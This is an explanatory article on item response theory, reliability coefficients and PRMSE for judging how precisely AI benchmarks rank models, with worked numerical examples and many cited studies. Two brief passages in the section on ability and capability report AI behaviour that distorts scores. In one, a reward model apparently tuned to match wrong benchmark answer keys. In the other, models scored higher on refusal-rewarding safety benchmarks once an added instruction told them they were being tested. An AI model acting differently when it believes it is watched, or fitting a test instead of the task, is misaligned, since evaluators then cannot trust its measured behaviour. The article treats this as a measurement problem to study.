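# Reliability and the prediction of ability from item response theory: how precisely AI benchmarks can rank models

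## Benchmark results as test data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models, and they usually publish the results as a leaderboard, a table of models and their scores. The score is most often accuracy, the percentage of items the model got right. Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for working with scores of this kind. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological measurement, developed it for exams and questionnaires, where a score is imperfect evidence of something nobody can observe directly.

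Suppose a leaderboard lists forty AI models tested on 1,000 items, with scores from 45% to 90%. Model A scores 82% and model B scores 81%, a gap of ten right answers. A may have more of whatever the benchmark measures, or the items may happen to include ten that suit A. The same uncertainty applies to every other gap in the table, so we need to know how much of the overall spread in scores comes from differences in ability and how much from accidents of particular answers. Test theory has two coefficients for this. Reliability is the share of variance in a score that ability explains, and the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is the share of variance in ability that the answers predict. Computing either requires a statistical model of how ability turns into right and wrong answers.

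### The response matrix

Benchmark results form a response matrix that has a row for each AI model and a column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The total of a row is the model's summed score, and accuracy is that score divided by the number of items. A leaderboard shows one number per model and leaves out the responses to individual items.

For AI benchmarks, the matrix usually has many more items than models. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, used 161 AI systems and 11,873 items from a question-answering benchmark, which gives about 1.9 million cells. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 AI models and 20,986 items. Human tests tend to have the opposite shape, with thousands of people and perhaps a few dozen questions. The shape affects which estimates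 are accurate. In the simulations of *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items made the ability estimates more accurate but did little for the estimates of item properties, while adding AI models did the reverse.

Some items cannot affect how models rank. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8% of their pool, because every generative AI model gave the same answer. A leaderboard lists only each model's average, so it does not show how many such items there are, which is one reason to want the full matrix of results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository that stores results item by item, in a common format, for this kind of analysis.

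### From ability to a right answer

Ability, written θ, is a hidden variable: one number for each AI model, which nobody observes and which one infers from the row of answers. A response model gives the probability P of a right answer from ability and the properties of the item. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review the three most common ones. The simplest is the Rasch model:

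P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is one half. Only the distance between ability and difficulty counts. The two-parameter logistic (2PL) model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination sets how steeply the chance of success climbs around the point θ = b. With a high value, the item splits AI models just below its difficulty from those just above; with a value near zero, weak and strong AI models do about equally well. The three-parameter logistic (3PL) model puts a floor under the curve:

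P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing parameter c is the probability that an AI model of very low ability answers an item correctly. It should be about 0.25 for a four-option multiple-choice item, though Land and Bikel point out that it can be lower when a wrong option is systematically attractive.

Under the 2PL model, an AI model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of success on an item with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0. At ability 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82%. Under the Rasch model, where the slope is 1, it would be 73%. Adding a guessing floor of 0.25 to the 2PL curve raises the chances to 63% and 86%. This narrows the gap between the two AI models from 32 points to 24, so the item provides weaker evidence of which model is more able.

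Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared item response formulas on eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 AI models. The Rasch model's assumption of equal discriminations failed on all eight, and the fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark by one standard criterion and on none by a stricter one. This is good evidence against the Rasch model but weaker evidence against the 3PL, because these benchmarks score free-text replies, which leave little room for guessing. Multiple-choice items may well need the guessing parameter, but the 2PL is still the sensible place to start.

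The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. The usual convention sets the average ability in some reference group to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An AI model with an ability of 1.2 is then 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average, and the same model would get a different number with another reference group.

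A model's estimated ability can differ greatly from its accuracy. An early experiment in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) tested whether a neural network could tell if one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The ability scale was set with human answers. On one group of items that were easy for everybody, the network's ability was −0.13, slightly below the average person, although its accuracy on the wider pool behind those items was 96.5%. On a harder group, it scored 78.9% and had an ability of 1.78, above 96% of people.

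### What the response model assumes

The 2PL model, as psychometricians normally use it, rests on five assumptions.

- A single ability accounts for everything systematic in an AI model's answers.
- Among AI models of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on any other (local independence).
- The chance of success rises with ability on every item.
- Each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every AI model.
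- Abilities follow some distribution, often a normal one, over the model population, which is the set of AI models whose spread is in question.

Estimation also requires the rows of the matrix to be independent of each other. Lalor and colleagues could reasonably assume this of crowd workers who had never met. AI models often share training data or descend from the same parent model, and Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had answer patterns correlated at 0.8 or more. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that a separate assumption, local independence, can be more problematic for some AI benchmarks than for ordinary tests.

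### Estimating ability from the answers

Once the item parameters are known, there are several ways to turn a row of answers into an ability. The expected a posteriori (EAP) score is the average ability given the answers. To compute it, start from the distribution of ability in the model population, f(θ). At each value of θ, work out how probable the observed answers would be; local independence makes this a simple product over items. Weight f(θ) by that probability, and take the mean:

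EAP = ∫ θ P(answers | θ) f(θ) dθ / ∫ P(answers | θ) f(θ) dθ

No other function of the answers predicts ability with a smaller mean squared error, provided the response model and the distribution are right.

Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. A test has three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations 1, 1.5 and 2, and ability has a standard normal distribution. Consider a test-taker who gets only the easiest item right. At ability −1 the probability of that pattern is 0.40, at ability 0 it is 0.32, and at ability 1 it has dropped to 0.08. Averaging over the whole population gives an EAP score of −0.41. There are eight possible patterns:

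| Easy, middle, hard item | Share of population | Summed score | EAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, wrong, wrong | 19% | 0 | −0.96 |
| right, wrong, wrong | 26% | 1 | −0.41 |
| wrong, right, wrong | 8% | 1 | −0.16 |
| wrong, wrong, right | 1% | 1 | 0.08 |
| right, right, wrong | 24% | 2 | 0.31 |
| right, wrong, right | 4% | 2 | 0.54 |
| wrong, right, right | 2% | 2 | 0.76 |
| right, right, right | 15% | 3 | 1.22 |

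Three patterns share a summed score of 1 but have different EAP scores because the items answered correctly differ in discrimination, not difficulty. In the product of the 2PL probabilities, the only term that involves both ability and the answers depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. The difficulties of those items enter a factor that is the same at every θ and cancels. A correct answer to the item with discrimination 2 therefore gives a higher score than a correct answer to the item with discrimination 1.5, even if the item with discrimination 2 is the easiest of the three. When every AI model answers every item, ranking by ability under the 2PL model is the same as ranking by the number of correct answers weighted by discrimination. Under the Rasch model all the weights are equal, so the ranking matches the ranking by accuracy. Difficulty affects the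 order only when AI models answer different items or when the response model is more complicated than the 2PL.

In practice, weighting the items changes the ranking little. Across the benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), the rank correlation between 2PL ability and the plain score was between 0.97 and 1.00. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that between 23% and 31% of their AI models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy, but they ranked more than 3,000 models, so ten places is only about a third of one percent of the list. Both findings are consistent with a stable broad order in which close neighbours change places. The question about A and B concerned such neighbours. Some evidence suggests that rankings by ability are steadier than rankings by accuracy. Rodriguez and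 colleagues repeatedly drew two separate samples of items from the same benchmark and found that the two rankings agreed better when based on ability, most clearly when the samples were small, though they call the gain modest.

EAP scores are also closer to the average than the abilities they predict. In the example, a perfect row gets a score of 1.22, yet 11% of a standard normal population lies above that. Three answers are too few to show how far an AI model is above the top item, so the EAP score is the average ability of those who would plausibly get all three right. This effect weakens with more items. Published "abilities" are not always EAP scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for instance, report the most probable ability instead of the average one, though the choice makes little difference with a long test.

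### Test information

How precisely do the answers fix an ability? For the 2PL model, an item's information at ability θ is

I(θ) = a² P(1 − P)

and the test information is the sum over items. One divided by its square root approximates the standard error of the ability estimate. The product P(1 − P) is largest when the chance of success is one half, so an item is most informative for AI models whose ability equals its difficulty, where its information is a²/4. Since discrimination enters as a square, an item with twice the discrimination counts, at that point, as much as four.

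In the three-item example, the test information at ability 0 is 0.20 + 0.56 + 0.42 = 1.18, which gives a standard error of about 0.92, though this approximation is rough for such a short test. The standard deviation of ability in the whole population is 1, so three items barely reduce the uncertainty about an AI model's ability. Forty-five items with discrimination 1.5 and difficulties equal to the model's ability would reduce the standard error to 0.2. At ability 3, far above the difficulty of the hardest of the three items, the test information is only 0.11 and the standard error is about 3.

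The same flattening distorts accuracy near the top of a leaderboard. In the example, the expected summed score rises by 0.85 of an item between abilities 0 and 1, but by only 0.17 between 2 and 3. One point of accuracy can therefore reflect a much larger difference in ability among the leaders than in the middle of the table. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports 19 AI models with safety scores between 0.95 and 1.00 whose abilities spread over a broad range, and presents this as added resolution. Some of that spread may be estimation error magnified by the stretched scale, because information is low where nearly every answer is right, unless the benchmark has enough discriminating items at that level.

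Benchmarks differ considerably in how informative their average item is. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that items from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, were similar in difficulty and discrimination and provided little information, whereas the science questions of ARC Challenge were more varied and far more informative. Five years earlier, *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) had listed HellaSwag among the three datasets best suited to separating the strongest AI models of the day. Information always depends on who takes the test, and the two studies calibrated on different AI models, so their results are only loosely comparable.

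The adaptive test of Li and colleagues updates the EAP ability estimate after each answer, then picks the next item at random from the five most informative at that estimate. It stops when the standard error falls below a set threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. On HellaSwag, ability estimates from 41 of the 5,600 items differed from the full-length estimates by 0.157 on average.

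### Item response theory in AI evaluation

Rasch published his response model in 1960, and the 2PL and 3PL models followed in 1968. Researchers first applied these models to AI using human answers. In 2016 Lalor and colleagues, who believed they were the first to bring the theory to language processing, had nearly 1,000 crowd workers answer each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, and kept 124 of the 180 items for their scale. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* credits Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in 2019, with the first study in machine learning to use the answers of AI models instead of people's. By 2021 Rodriguez and colleagues were fitting response models to a whole public leaderboard. The formulas are unchanged, but the AI models from that period are outdated, and the findings about which datasets could still separate strong ones no longer hold. The number of AI models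 available as test-takers has grown since, though unevenly. In 2025 Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated on 102 AI models, while Li and colleagues used more than 3,000 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results. The 2026 studies of Land and Bikel and of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used newer and more varied AI models, but only in the low hundreds.

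### Ability and capability

In a response model, "ability" means a position on a scale fitted to a particular response matrix. It is easily confused with capability, which is what an AI model can do in the world. Whether ability indicates capability is a separate question, and estimating ability more precisely does not answer it. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, likewise limit the term to performance within one benchmark domain and one evaluation protocol, and warn against reading it as general intelligence or reasoning competence.

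A model's ability in the technical sense can differ in either direction from what the model can actually do. Land and Bikel looked for items whose official answer is wrong, and found one reward model (an AI model that scores other systems' replies) that agreed with the wrong answers 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. Either way, matching a wrong answer key counts as success and can only raise estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues changed AI models' behaviour without changing what the models could do. They added an instruction telling the models that they were being tested and must be as cautious as possible. On most of their benchmarks, the answer scored as right is a refusal, so more caution raises the same model's ability in the technical sense.

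## Reliability: how much of the spread in scores comes from ability

In Liu and colleagues' three-item example, an AI model of ability 0 has a 73% chance of getting the easy item right, a 50% chance on the middle item and a 12% chance on the hard one. Its expected summed score is 0.73 + 0.50 + 0.12 = 1.35. The model can only get 0, 1, 2 or 3 items right, so its actual score will always differ from 1.35. In test theory, the expected score is the true score, and measurement error is the difference between the true score and the actual score.

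### True score and error

Any number computed from the answers has a true score, whether it is an accuracy, a summed score or an estimated ability. For an observed score x, the true score is τ = E(x | θ), the expected value of x at ability θ. The observed score then splits into two parts:

x = τ + ε

Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave this split its standard form in a textbook of 1968. It holds by definition. Since τ is the average of x at each ability, the errors ε average zero at each ability, and so they are uncorrelated with the true scores. The variances over the model population therefore add up:

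Var(x) = Var(τ) + Var(ε)

The expected value can be read as the average score of one test-taker who sits the test many times with no memory of it, or as the average score of many test-takers of the same ability. The second reading is often easier to apply to AI models because some settings make a model give the same answers every time. Rerunning the model then reveals no measurement error, but two models of equal ability can still get different items right.

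The true score is an average over repetitions of the test. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, warn against taking it as the real amount of whatever the test is supposed to measure. It includes anything that pushes a score the same way in every repetition, such as extra caution on a benchmark that rewards refusals. Such distortions are a problem of validity, and they can leave reliability unchanged or even raise it.

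### Reliability as a share of variance

Reliability is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores:

Reliability = Var(τ) / Var(x)

Reliability ranges from 0, when all the variance in observed scores is error, to 1, when none of it is. It is also the R-squared we would get if we knew every AI model's ability and used it to predict the observed score in a regression. The best prediction at each ability is the average score there, τ, so the regression explains a variance of Var(τ), and R-squared is that variance divided by the total variance of the observed scores. Liu and colleagues take this regression view from the psychometrician Roderick McDonald, who set it out in 2011, and extend it to response models like the 2PL.

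Reliability also equals the squared correlation between observed and true scores. Under the 2PL model, it differs from the squared correlation between observed scores and ability, because the expected summed score is an S-shaped function of ability and ordinary correlation measures only linear association.

In the three-item example, the summed score has a mean of 1.42 and a variance of 0.925 across the eight answer patterns, weighted by their shares of the population.

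The error in that variance is the part that remains when ability is fixed. At a fixed ability, a right-or-wrong answer has variance P(1 − P), and under local independence the variances of the three answers add. Averaged over a standard normal population, they are 0.178, 0.177 and 0.112, which total 0.467. The remaining 0.458 is variance in true scores. The reliability of the summed score is 0.458 / 0.925, or 0.4951 in the more exact figures of Liu and colleagues, so about half of the spread in scores on this very short test is noise.

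Many response models have no convenient formula for these variances, but simulation works for all of them. The simulation draws many abilities, generates answers from the response model, scores the answers and regresses these observed scores on the true scores. Liu and colleagues got a reliability of 0.4942 for the summed score this way.

### Why each scoring rule has its own reliability

The EAP score uses the same three answers and has a reliability of 0.5146. Its variance is 0.496, of which 0.255 is variance in true EAP scores. The improvement is small here, and comes from giving more weight to items with higher discrimination, whose answers depend more on ability. Liu and colleagues also work through a test with continuous answers and a linear response model. The three items in that test differ more in quality, and the reliability is 0.51 for the plain sum and 0.58 for the EAP score.

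A reliability coefficient therefore depends on the scoring rule, the response model and the population, as well as on the benchmark. If a leaderboard ranks AI models by estimated ability, the reliability of their accuracy scores is the wrong figure to report. Lee and Harris similarly warn that, in human tests, a coefficient for the number of correct answers does not measure how stable ability estimates are.

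A reliable score can also be far from ability. An AI model of ability 2 that took the three-item test repeatedly would average an EAP score of only about 1.06, because EAP scores from so few answers stay close to the population average. Reliability does not count this average shortfall of 0.94 as error, because it is part of the true score. PRMSE, the share of the variance in ability that the answers predict, does count it and is slightly lower than reliability, at 0.4960.

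### Parallel forms and test length

We can't observe true scores, so estimating reliability requires some form of repeated measurement. The oldest method uses two parallel forms, which are versions of a test where each test-taker has the same true score on both and the errors are uncorrelated with equal variance. Since the two sets of scores share only the true scores, their covariance is Var(τ), and their correlation is the reliability of either form.

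Benchmark developers rarely write a complete second version. They can instead split the items into halves, score each AI model on both and correlate the results. That correlation is the reliability of a test half as long. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the correction for length. If a test has reliability R, a test u times as long, made of parallel material, has reliability

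R(u) = uR / (1 + (u − 1)R)

In a test u times as long, every true score is u times as large, so the variance of true scores grows by a factor of u². The errors are independent and partly cancel, so their variance grows only by a factor of u. When a test is split into halves, the full test is twice as long as each half, so u is 2 and the formula becomes 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. Lengthening the three-item test to ten parallel sets, 30 items in all, would raise the reliability of the summed score from 0.495 to 0.91.

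The result depends on how the benchmark is split. If it has mathematics and law sections, each half should include both subjects, since otherwise the halves are not parallel. Even sensible splits give somewhat different results.

### Alpha and omega

Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach named in 1951, removes the need to choose a split. For a test of k items, where Var(xᵢ) is the variance of the score on item i,

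α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σ Var(xᵢ) / Var(x))

The formula is easier to follow using a k × k table of covariances between items. The k(k − 1) entries off the diagonal are covariances between different items, which can come only from ability if the errors on different items are unrelated. The k entries on the diagonal are the items' own variances, which mix ability with error. Alpha replaces each of these variances with the average covariance between different items, adds up the whole table and divides by the variance of the total score. When every answer is right or wrong, alpha equals Kuder and Richardson's older KR-20 coefficient. Alpha requires no response model, so anyone with a response matrix can compute it.

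In the three-item test, the items' variances are 0.211, 0.250 and 0.174, and alpha is 0.47, a little below the actual reliability of 0.495. Alpha equals reliability only if the true scores on any two items differ only by a constant, a condition called essential tau-equivalence. Items with different discriminations and difficulties violate it. Alpha uses the average covariance between items to estimate how much of the items' own variances comes from ability. When the condition is violated, this estimate is too low, so alpha is too low as well.

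Coefficient omega allows for items of unequal quality. It comes from a linear response model in which item i has a loading λᵢ, the amount by which its score rises with each unit of ability, and an error variance ψᵢ. With ability scaled to a variance of 1,

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σψᵢ)

Liu and colleagues' continuous test has loadings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and error variances of 0.91, 0.75 and 0.51. Omega, the exact reliability of the summed score, is 2.25 / (2.25 + 2.17) = 0.51. Alpha is 0.48, and would equal omega if all the loadings were equal. For right-or-wrong items, omega is only an approximation, because the chance of success cannot keep rising linearly with ability.

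Textbooks often describe alpha as a lower bound on reliability, which Lord and Novick proved for the case where errors on different items are uncorrelated. If some items share a passage or a trick, what they share raises alpha as though it were ability, and alpha can exceed the true reliability. An alpha computed from a few dozen AI models can also land above or below its population value because of sampling error.

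Lee and Harris object to the phrase for another reason. Alpha can reflect only the kinds of error that vary within the data. Suppose a tester runs each AI model once, with one prompt format, and the format helps some models on every item. This raises the covariances between items, so alpha counts the format's effect as ability. Alpha is then too high as a measure of how consistent the scores would be across prompt formats, even if the errors on single items are small. Cronbach himself wrote in 2004 that he no longer considered alpha the best way to examine most data.

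### A benchmark of 500 items

Benchmarks are much longer than the three-item test. One might have 500 right-or-wrong items and be used to test AI models ranging from weak to strong. In this example, the models' mean accuracy is 0.70 and the standard deviation of their true accuracy is 0.15, so the variance of true scores is 0.15² = 0.0225.

The error variance has a simple upper limit. If an AI model had the same chance p of getting each item right, its number of correct answers would follow a binomial distribution, and the error variance of its accuracy would be p(1 − p) / 500. Real items differ in difficulty, which can only reduce this figure, because nearly certain successes and failures add little variance. Differences between AI models reduce the average further. So the error variance is at most 0.70 × 0.30 / 500 = 0.00042, and

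Reliability ≥ 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.00042) = 0.98

This calculation needs no item parameters and no fitted response model. It does need local independence, and it treats the benchmark's items as fixed. The square root of the error variance is the standard error of measurement, here at most two percentage points of accuracy. The same steps give limits for other lengths:

| Number of items | Standard error of accuracy, at most | Reliability, at least |
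|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 points | 0.73 |
| 60 | 5.9 points | 0.87 |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 0.91 |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 0.998 |

Most of the gain in reliability comes from the first hundred items. Going from 500 items to 5,000 adds less than 0.02 to the reliability, but it cuts the standard error by more than two thirds. The standard error is more useful for telling apart models with similar scores. All the reliabilities in the table depend on the wide spread of 0.15. With a narrower set of AI models, the same items and the same errors would give a lower reliability.

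### Published values for AI benchmarks

Few reliability coefficients have been published for capability benchmarks with AI models as the test-takers. The most direct evidence is in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), which used the results of 591 language models to build short versions of HellaSwag, Winogrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The short versions had about 60 items each, and their omega values were 0.96 for Winogrande and 0.99 for the other two.

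These values are very high for 60 items. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.99 from 60 equally good items requires an average correlation between items of about 0.62. In the 500-item benchmark above, the average correlation would be about 0.1. If half of the AI models get each of two items right, a correlation of 0.62 means that a model that answers one correctly has an 81% chance of answering the other correctly, while a model that fails the first has a 19% chance. Careful selection of items probably explains part of the high reliability, and a population that mixes very weak and very strong models would explain more. A developer who picked 60 items at random, or tested only models of similar strength, should not expect 0.99.

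The short versions correlated at about 0.90 with the full benchmarks. If the short and full versions had the same true scores, apart from a change of scale, reliabilities this high would allow a correlation of 0.96 or more. Some of the gap may arise because the relationship between the two sets of scores is nonlinear. The selected items may also measure something slightly different from the full set, which a high omega does not rule out.

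Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, computed alpha on far larger response matrices, with 1,823 to 5,000 AI models and 1,267 to 14,042 items. They scored the models on selected halves of five benchmarks and used alpha to check that these halves were about as reliable as comparison halves of the same length. They report that the differences in alpha never exceeded 0.00134, but they don't report the alpha values themselves.

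Differences that small are almost inevitable at these lengths. Half of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, is about 7,000 items. Even if the AI models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.10, the binomial limit would put the reliability of such a half above 0.996, so two halves could hardly differ in reliability. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, the shortest of the five benchmarks. So for benchmarks with thousands of items, alpha is a weak way to tell a better selection of items from a worse one.

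At the other extreme, *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.56 across five task scores meant to measure how well AI models judge their own confidence. With only eight models tested, the standard 95% interval for this alpha would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. The tasks were also meant to measure different things, so a high alpha would have been evidence against the design.

Reliability coefficients are easier to find for questionnaires about the values or personality of AI models, which follow the practice of psychology more closely. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports alphas from 0.76 to 0.96 for scales of values such as power and benevolence, and cites the usual convention that anything above 0.70 is acceptable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also uses alpha across AI models, but first averages 30 runs of each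 item, which removes much of the run-to-run error in a single run. Neither result applies to capability benchmarks. The 0.70 convention doesn't apply either, because it suits short questionnaires, and the 500-item benchmark above would pass it with about 25 of its items.

Some published figures called reliabilities don't measure how much of the spread in AI models' scores comes from ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard and gives reliabilities of 0.53 for plain benchmark scores and 0.97 for an estimated general ability. These figures measure how consistently performance rises with model size across different settings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses marginal reliability, a coefficient based on the average error variance of a response model's estimates. The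 AI models in that study are judges, and the estimates concern the quality of the material they rate.

Few reliability values have been published for AI benchmarks, although the methods and data needed to compute them exist. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, covers alpha, omega, split halves and the Spearman–Brown formula, with benchmarks as the application. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks and released the score of every model on every item, so anyone could compute alpha for each benchmark. To check that their rankings were dependable, they compared them with those of HELM, an earlier large collection of results. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, after they set aside four on which differences in answer format had distorted the scores. This is weak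 evidence, because only three AI models were in both collections.

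## PRMSE: how well the answers predict ability

Reliability is the R-squared from predicting an observed score from ability. Someone reading a leaderboard wants to do the reverse and predict ability from the answers. PRMSE is the R-squared from predicting a hidden score, usually ability itself, from the answers to all the items.

### Why the EAP score is the best predictor

Suppose we had to guess an AI model's ability without seeing any of its answers. The guess with the smallest mean squared error is the population average, and its mean squared error is the variance of ability, Var(θ), which is 1 in the three-item example.

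Now suppose we see the model's row of answers, y. The average ability given those answers is the EAP score. The variance of ability given the same answers, Var(θ | y), is the uncertainty that remains, which statisticians call the posterior variance. The law of total variance splits the original uncertainty into two parts:

Var(θ) = Var(EAP) + E[Var(θ | y)]

The first part is the variance between response patterns, and the second is the average variance within them.

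Any other predictor does worse. Call it g(y). Its error, θ − g, is the sum of θ − EAP and EAP − g. Within one response pattern the second piece is a constant and the first averages zero, so their product averages zero too and the squares simply add:

E[(θ − g)²] = E[Var(θ | y)] + E[(EAP − g)²]

The first term does not depend on g. The second term is zero only when g equals the EAP score for every response pattern. This argument holds for any response model and any distribution of ability, as long as the EAP score is computed from the correct model and distribution.

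### PRMSE as a share of variance

The proportional reduction in mean squared error compares the two guesses:

PRMSE = (Var(θ) − E[Var(θ | y)]) / Var(θ) = Var(EAP) / Var(θ)

PRMSE is 0 if the answers contain no information about ability and 1 if they determine it exactly. It also equals the squared correlation between ability and the EAP score. The prediction error θ − EAP is uncorrelated with the EAP score, so the covariance of θ with the EAP score is Var(EAP), and the squared correlation reduces to Var(EAP)/Var(θ), which is the PRMSE.

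In the three-item example, the eight EAP scores, weighted by their shares of the population, have a variance of 0.496. Ability has a variance of 1, so the PRMSE is also 0.496. Using the answers to predict ability reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.504, and the typical error, its square root, from 1 standard deviation of ability to 0.71. The typical error shrinks slowly as PRMSE rises. It is still 0.32 at a PRMSE of 0.90 and falls to 0.10 only at 0.99.

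A straight-line prediction from the summed score would explain 48% of the variance in ability, against 49.6% for the EAP score. So knowing which items an AI model got right adds very little here to knowing how many it got right. This fits the near-perfect rank correlations between accuracy and estimated ability on real benchmarks.

PRMSE is an average over the whole model population. A benchmark can have a high PRMSE and still measure the few strongest AI models imprecisely, if they get nearly everything right. Test information at their level of ability better shows how precisely the benchmark measures them.

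### Which hidden score?

We can also use the answers to predict another hidden score, the true summed score, which is the number of items an AI model would get right on average. Liu and colleagues calculate its PRMSE in the same way, by dividing the variance of its EAP score by the variance of the true summed score. For the three-item test, this is about 0.24 / 0.46, or 0.5150 using their more exact figures, slightly higher than the 0.4960 for ability.

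The answers are the same in both calculations, so the difference must come from the scale. The true summed score is an S-shaped function of ability, and for AI models with abilities of 2 and 3 it differs by only 0.17 of an item. Three answers can barely distinguish these models. Confusing them is a large error on the ability scale, where they differ by 1, but a small one on the summed-score scale.

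In the test with continuous answers and a linear response model, the true summed score is 1.5 times ability. Multiplying a hidden score by a constant multiplies its variance and the variance of its EAP score by the same factor, which leaves PRMSE unchanged. PRMSE is therefore 0.5821 for both the true summed score and ability.

Any nonlinear transformation of ability can change PRMSE. *On a General Theoretical Framework of Reliability* (Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares, 2024) gives the example of converting ability to a percentile rank. The order of the test-takers and the evidence stay the same, but the PRMSE usually changes. Reliability stays the same under any one-to-one transformation of ability, because its outcome is the observed score and the transformation doesn't change the predictions of that score. Since the ability scale is partly a convention, a difference of 0.02 between the PRMSEs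 of two benchmarks on different scales means very little. For people who care only about order, the same paper describes alternatives such as coefficient sigma, which is closely related to Spearman's rank correlation and is unaffected by any order-preserving change of scale.

### When PRMSE equals reliability

In the three-item example, the PRMSE of ability is slightly below the EAP score's reliability of 0.5146. In the linear example, both are 0.5821. Liu and colleagues prove that the two coefficients are equal if and only if ability correlates perfectly with the true EAP score, which is the average EAP score of AI models at a given ability. Otherwise, reliability is larger.

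The proof is short. Measurement error is uncorrelated with ability, so an observed score x can covary with ability only through its true score τ. A little algebra then gives

Corr²(x, θ) = Reliability(x) × Corr²(τ, θ)

When x is the EAP score, the left-hand side is PRMSE. The last factor is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when τ is a straight-line function of θ. In the linear example, the true EAP score is 0.58 times ability, so the factor is 1. In the three-item 2PL example, the factor must be 0.4960 / 0.5146 = 0.964, which means τ and θ have a correlation of 0.98. The relationship is not a straight line there because three answers can move the estimate only a limited distance.

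Kim (2012), in *A Note on the Reliability Coefficients for Item Response Model-Based Ability Estimates*, reached the same ordering for tests of a single ability and judged the difference negligible in practice. That judgement is plausible for a long benchmark, where EAP scores track ability closely over most of the range, but it isn't safe when there are several hidden variables. Liu and colleagues analysed a 14-item depression questionnaire using a response model with two hidden variables, one for whether people have symptoms at all and one for how often they have them. The EAP score had a reliability of 0.91 and a PRMSE of 0.88 for the first variable, and 0.85 and 0.72 for the second. Someone who answers "never" reveals nothing further about frequency, so the estimate of frequency has to depend on the other variable. The estimate can then be consistent without being close to the true value.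 A benchmark that grades a program's quality only if the program runs would have much the same structure.

The PRMSE of a true score is at least as large as the reliability of the corresponding observed score. For the summed score in the 2PL example, the PRMSE is 0.5150 and the reliability is 0.4951. In the linear example, they are 0.5821 and 0.5090. So the best prediction of an AI model's long-run accuracy on a benchmark generally depends on which items the model got right as well as how many.

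### Rival names

Many authors call PRMSE "reliability", including Liu and colleagues themselves in some of their work. Other names are more specific but not much safer.

Kim distinguishes two coefficients for ability estimates. Parallel-forms reliability is the reliability of the estimates, and squared-correlation reliability is the squared correlation between the estimates and ability. Squared-correlation reliability equals PRMSE for EAP scores and is at most PRMSE for any other estimate, such as the single most probable ability.

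"Marginal reliability" can mean either parallel-forms reliability or PRMSE. In 1984, Bert Green and colleagues defined it as one minus the ratio of the average error variance at fixed ability to the variance of the estimates. Kim shows that this is parallel-forms reliability. In 1991, Stephen Sireci, David Thissen and Howard Wainer cited that definition but replaced the error variance with the posterior variance and the variance of the estimates with the variance of ability, which gives PRMSE. When a paper reports a marginal reliability without its formula, for AI models or for people, readers have to guess which one was calculated.

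A third version, called empirical reliability in the statistical package mirt, divides the variance of the EAP scores by the sum of that variance and the average posterior variance. If the response model and the distribution of ability are right, the sum is the variance of ability and the result is PRMSE. In a real sample, the sum may differ from the variance of ability that the response model assumes. Suppose the response model sets that variance to 1, and the EAP scores on a leaderboard have a variance of 0.60 and an average posterior variance of 0.10. The sum is only 0.70, because these AI models are more alike than the response model assumes. One minus the average posterior variance gives 0.90, the variance of the EAP scores alone gives 0.60, and the empirical version gives 0.86.

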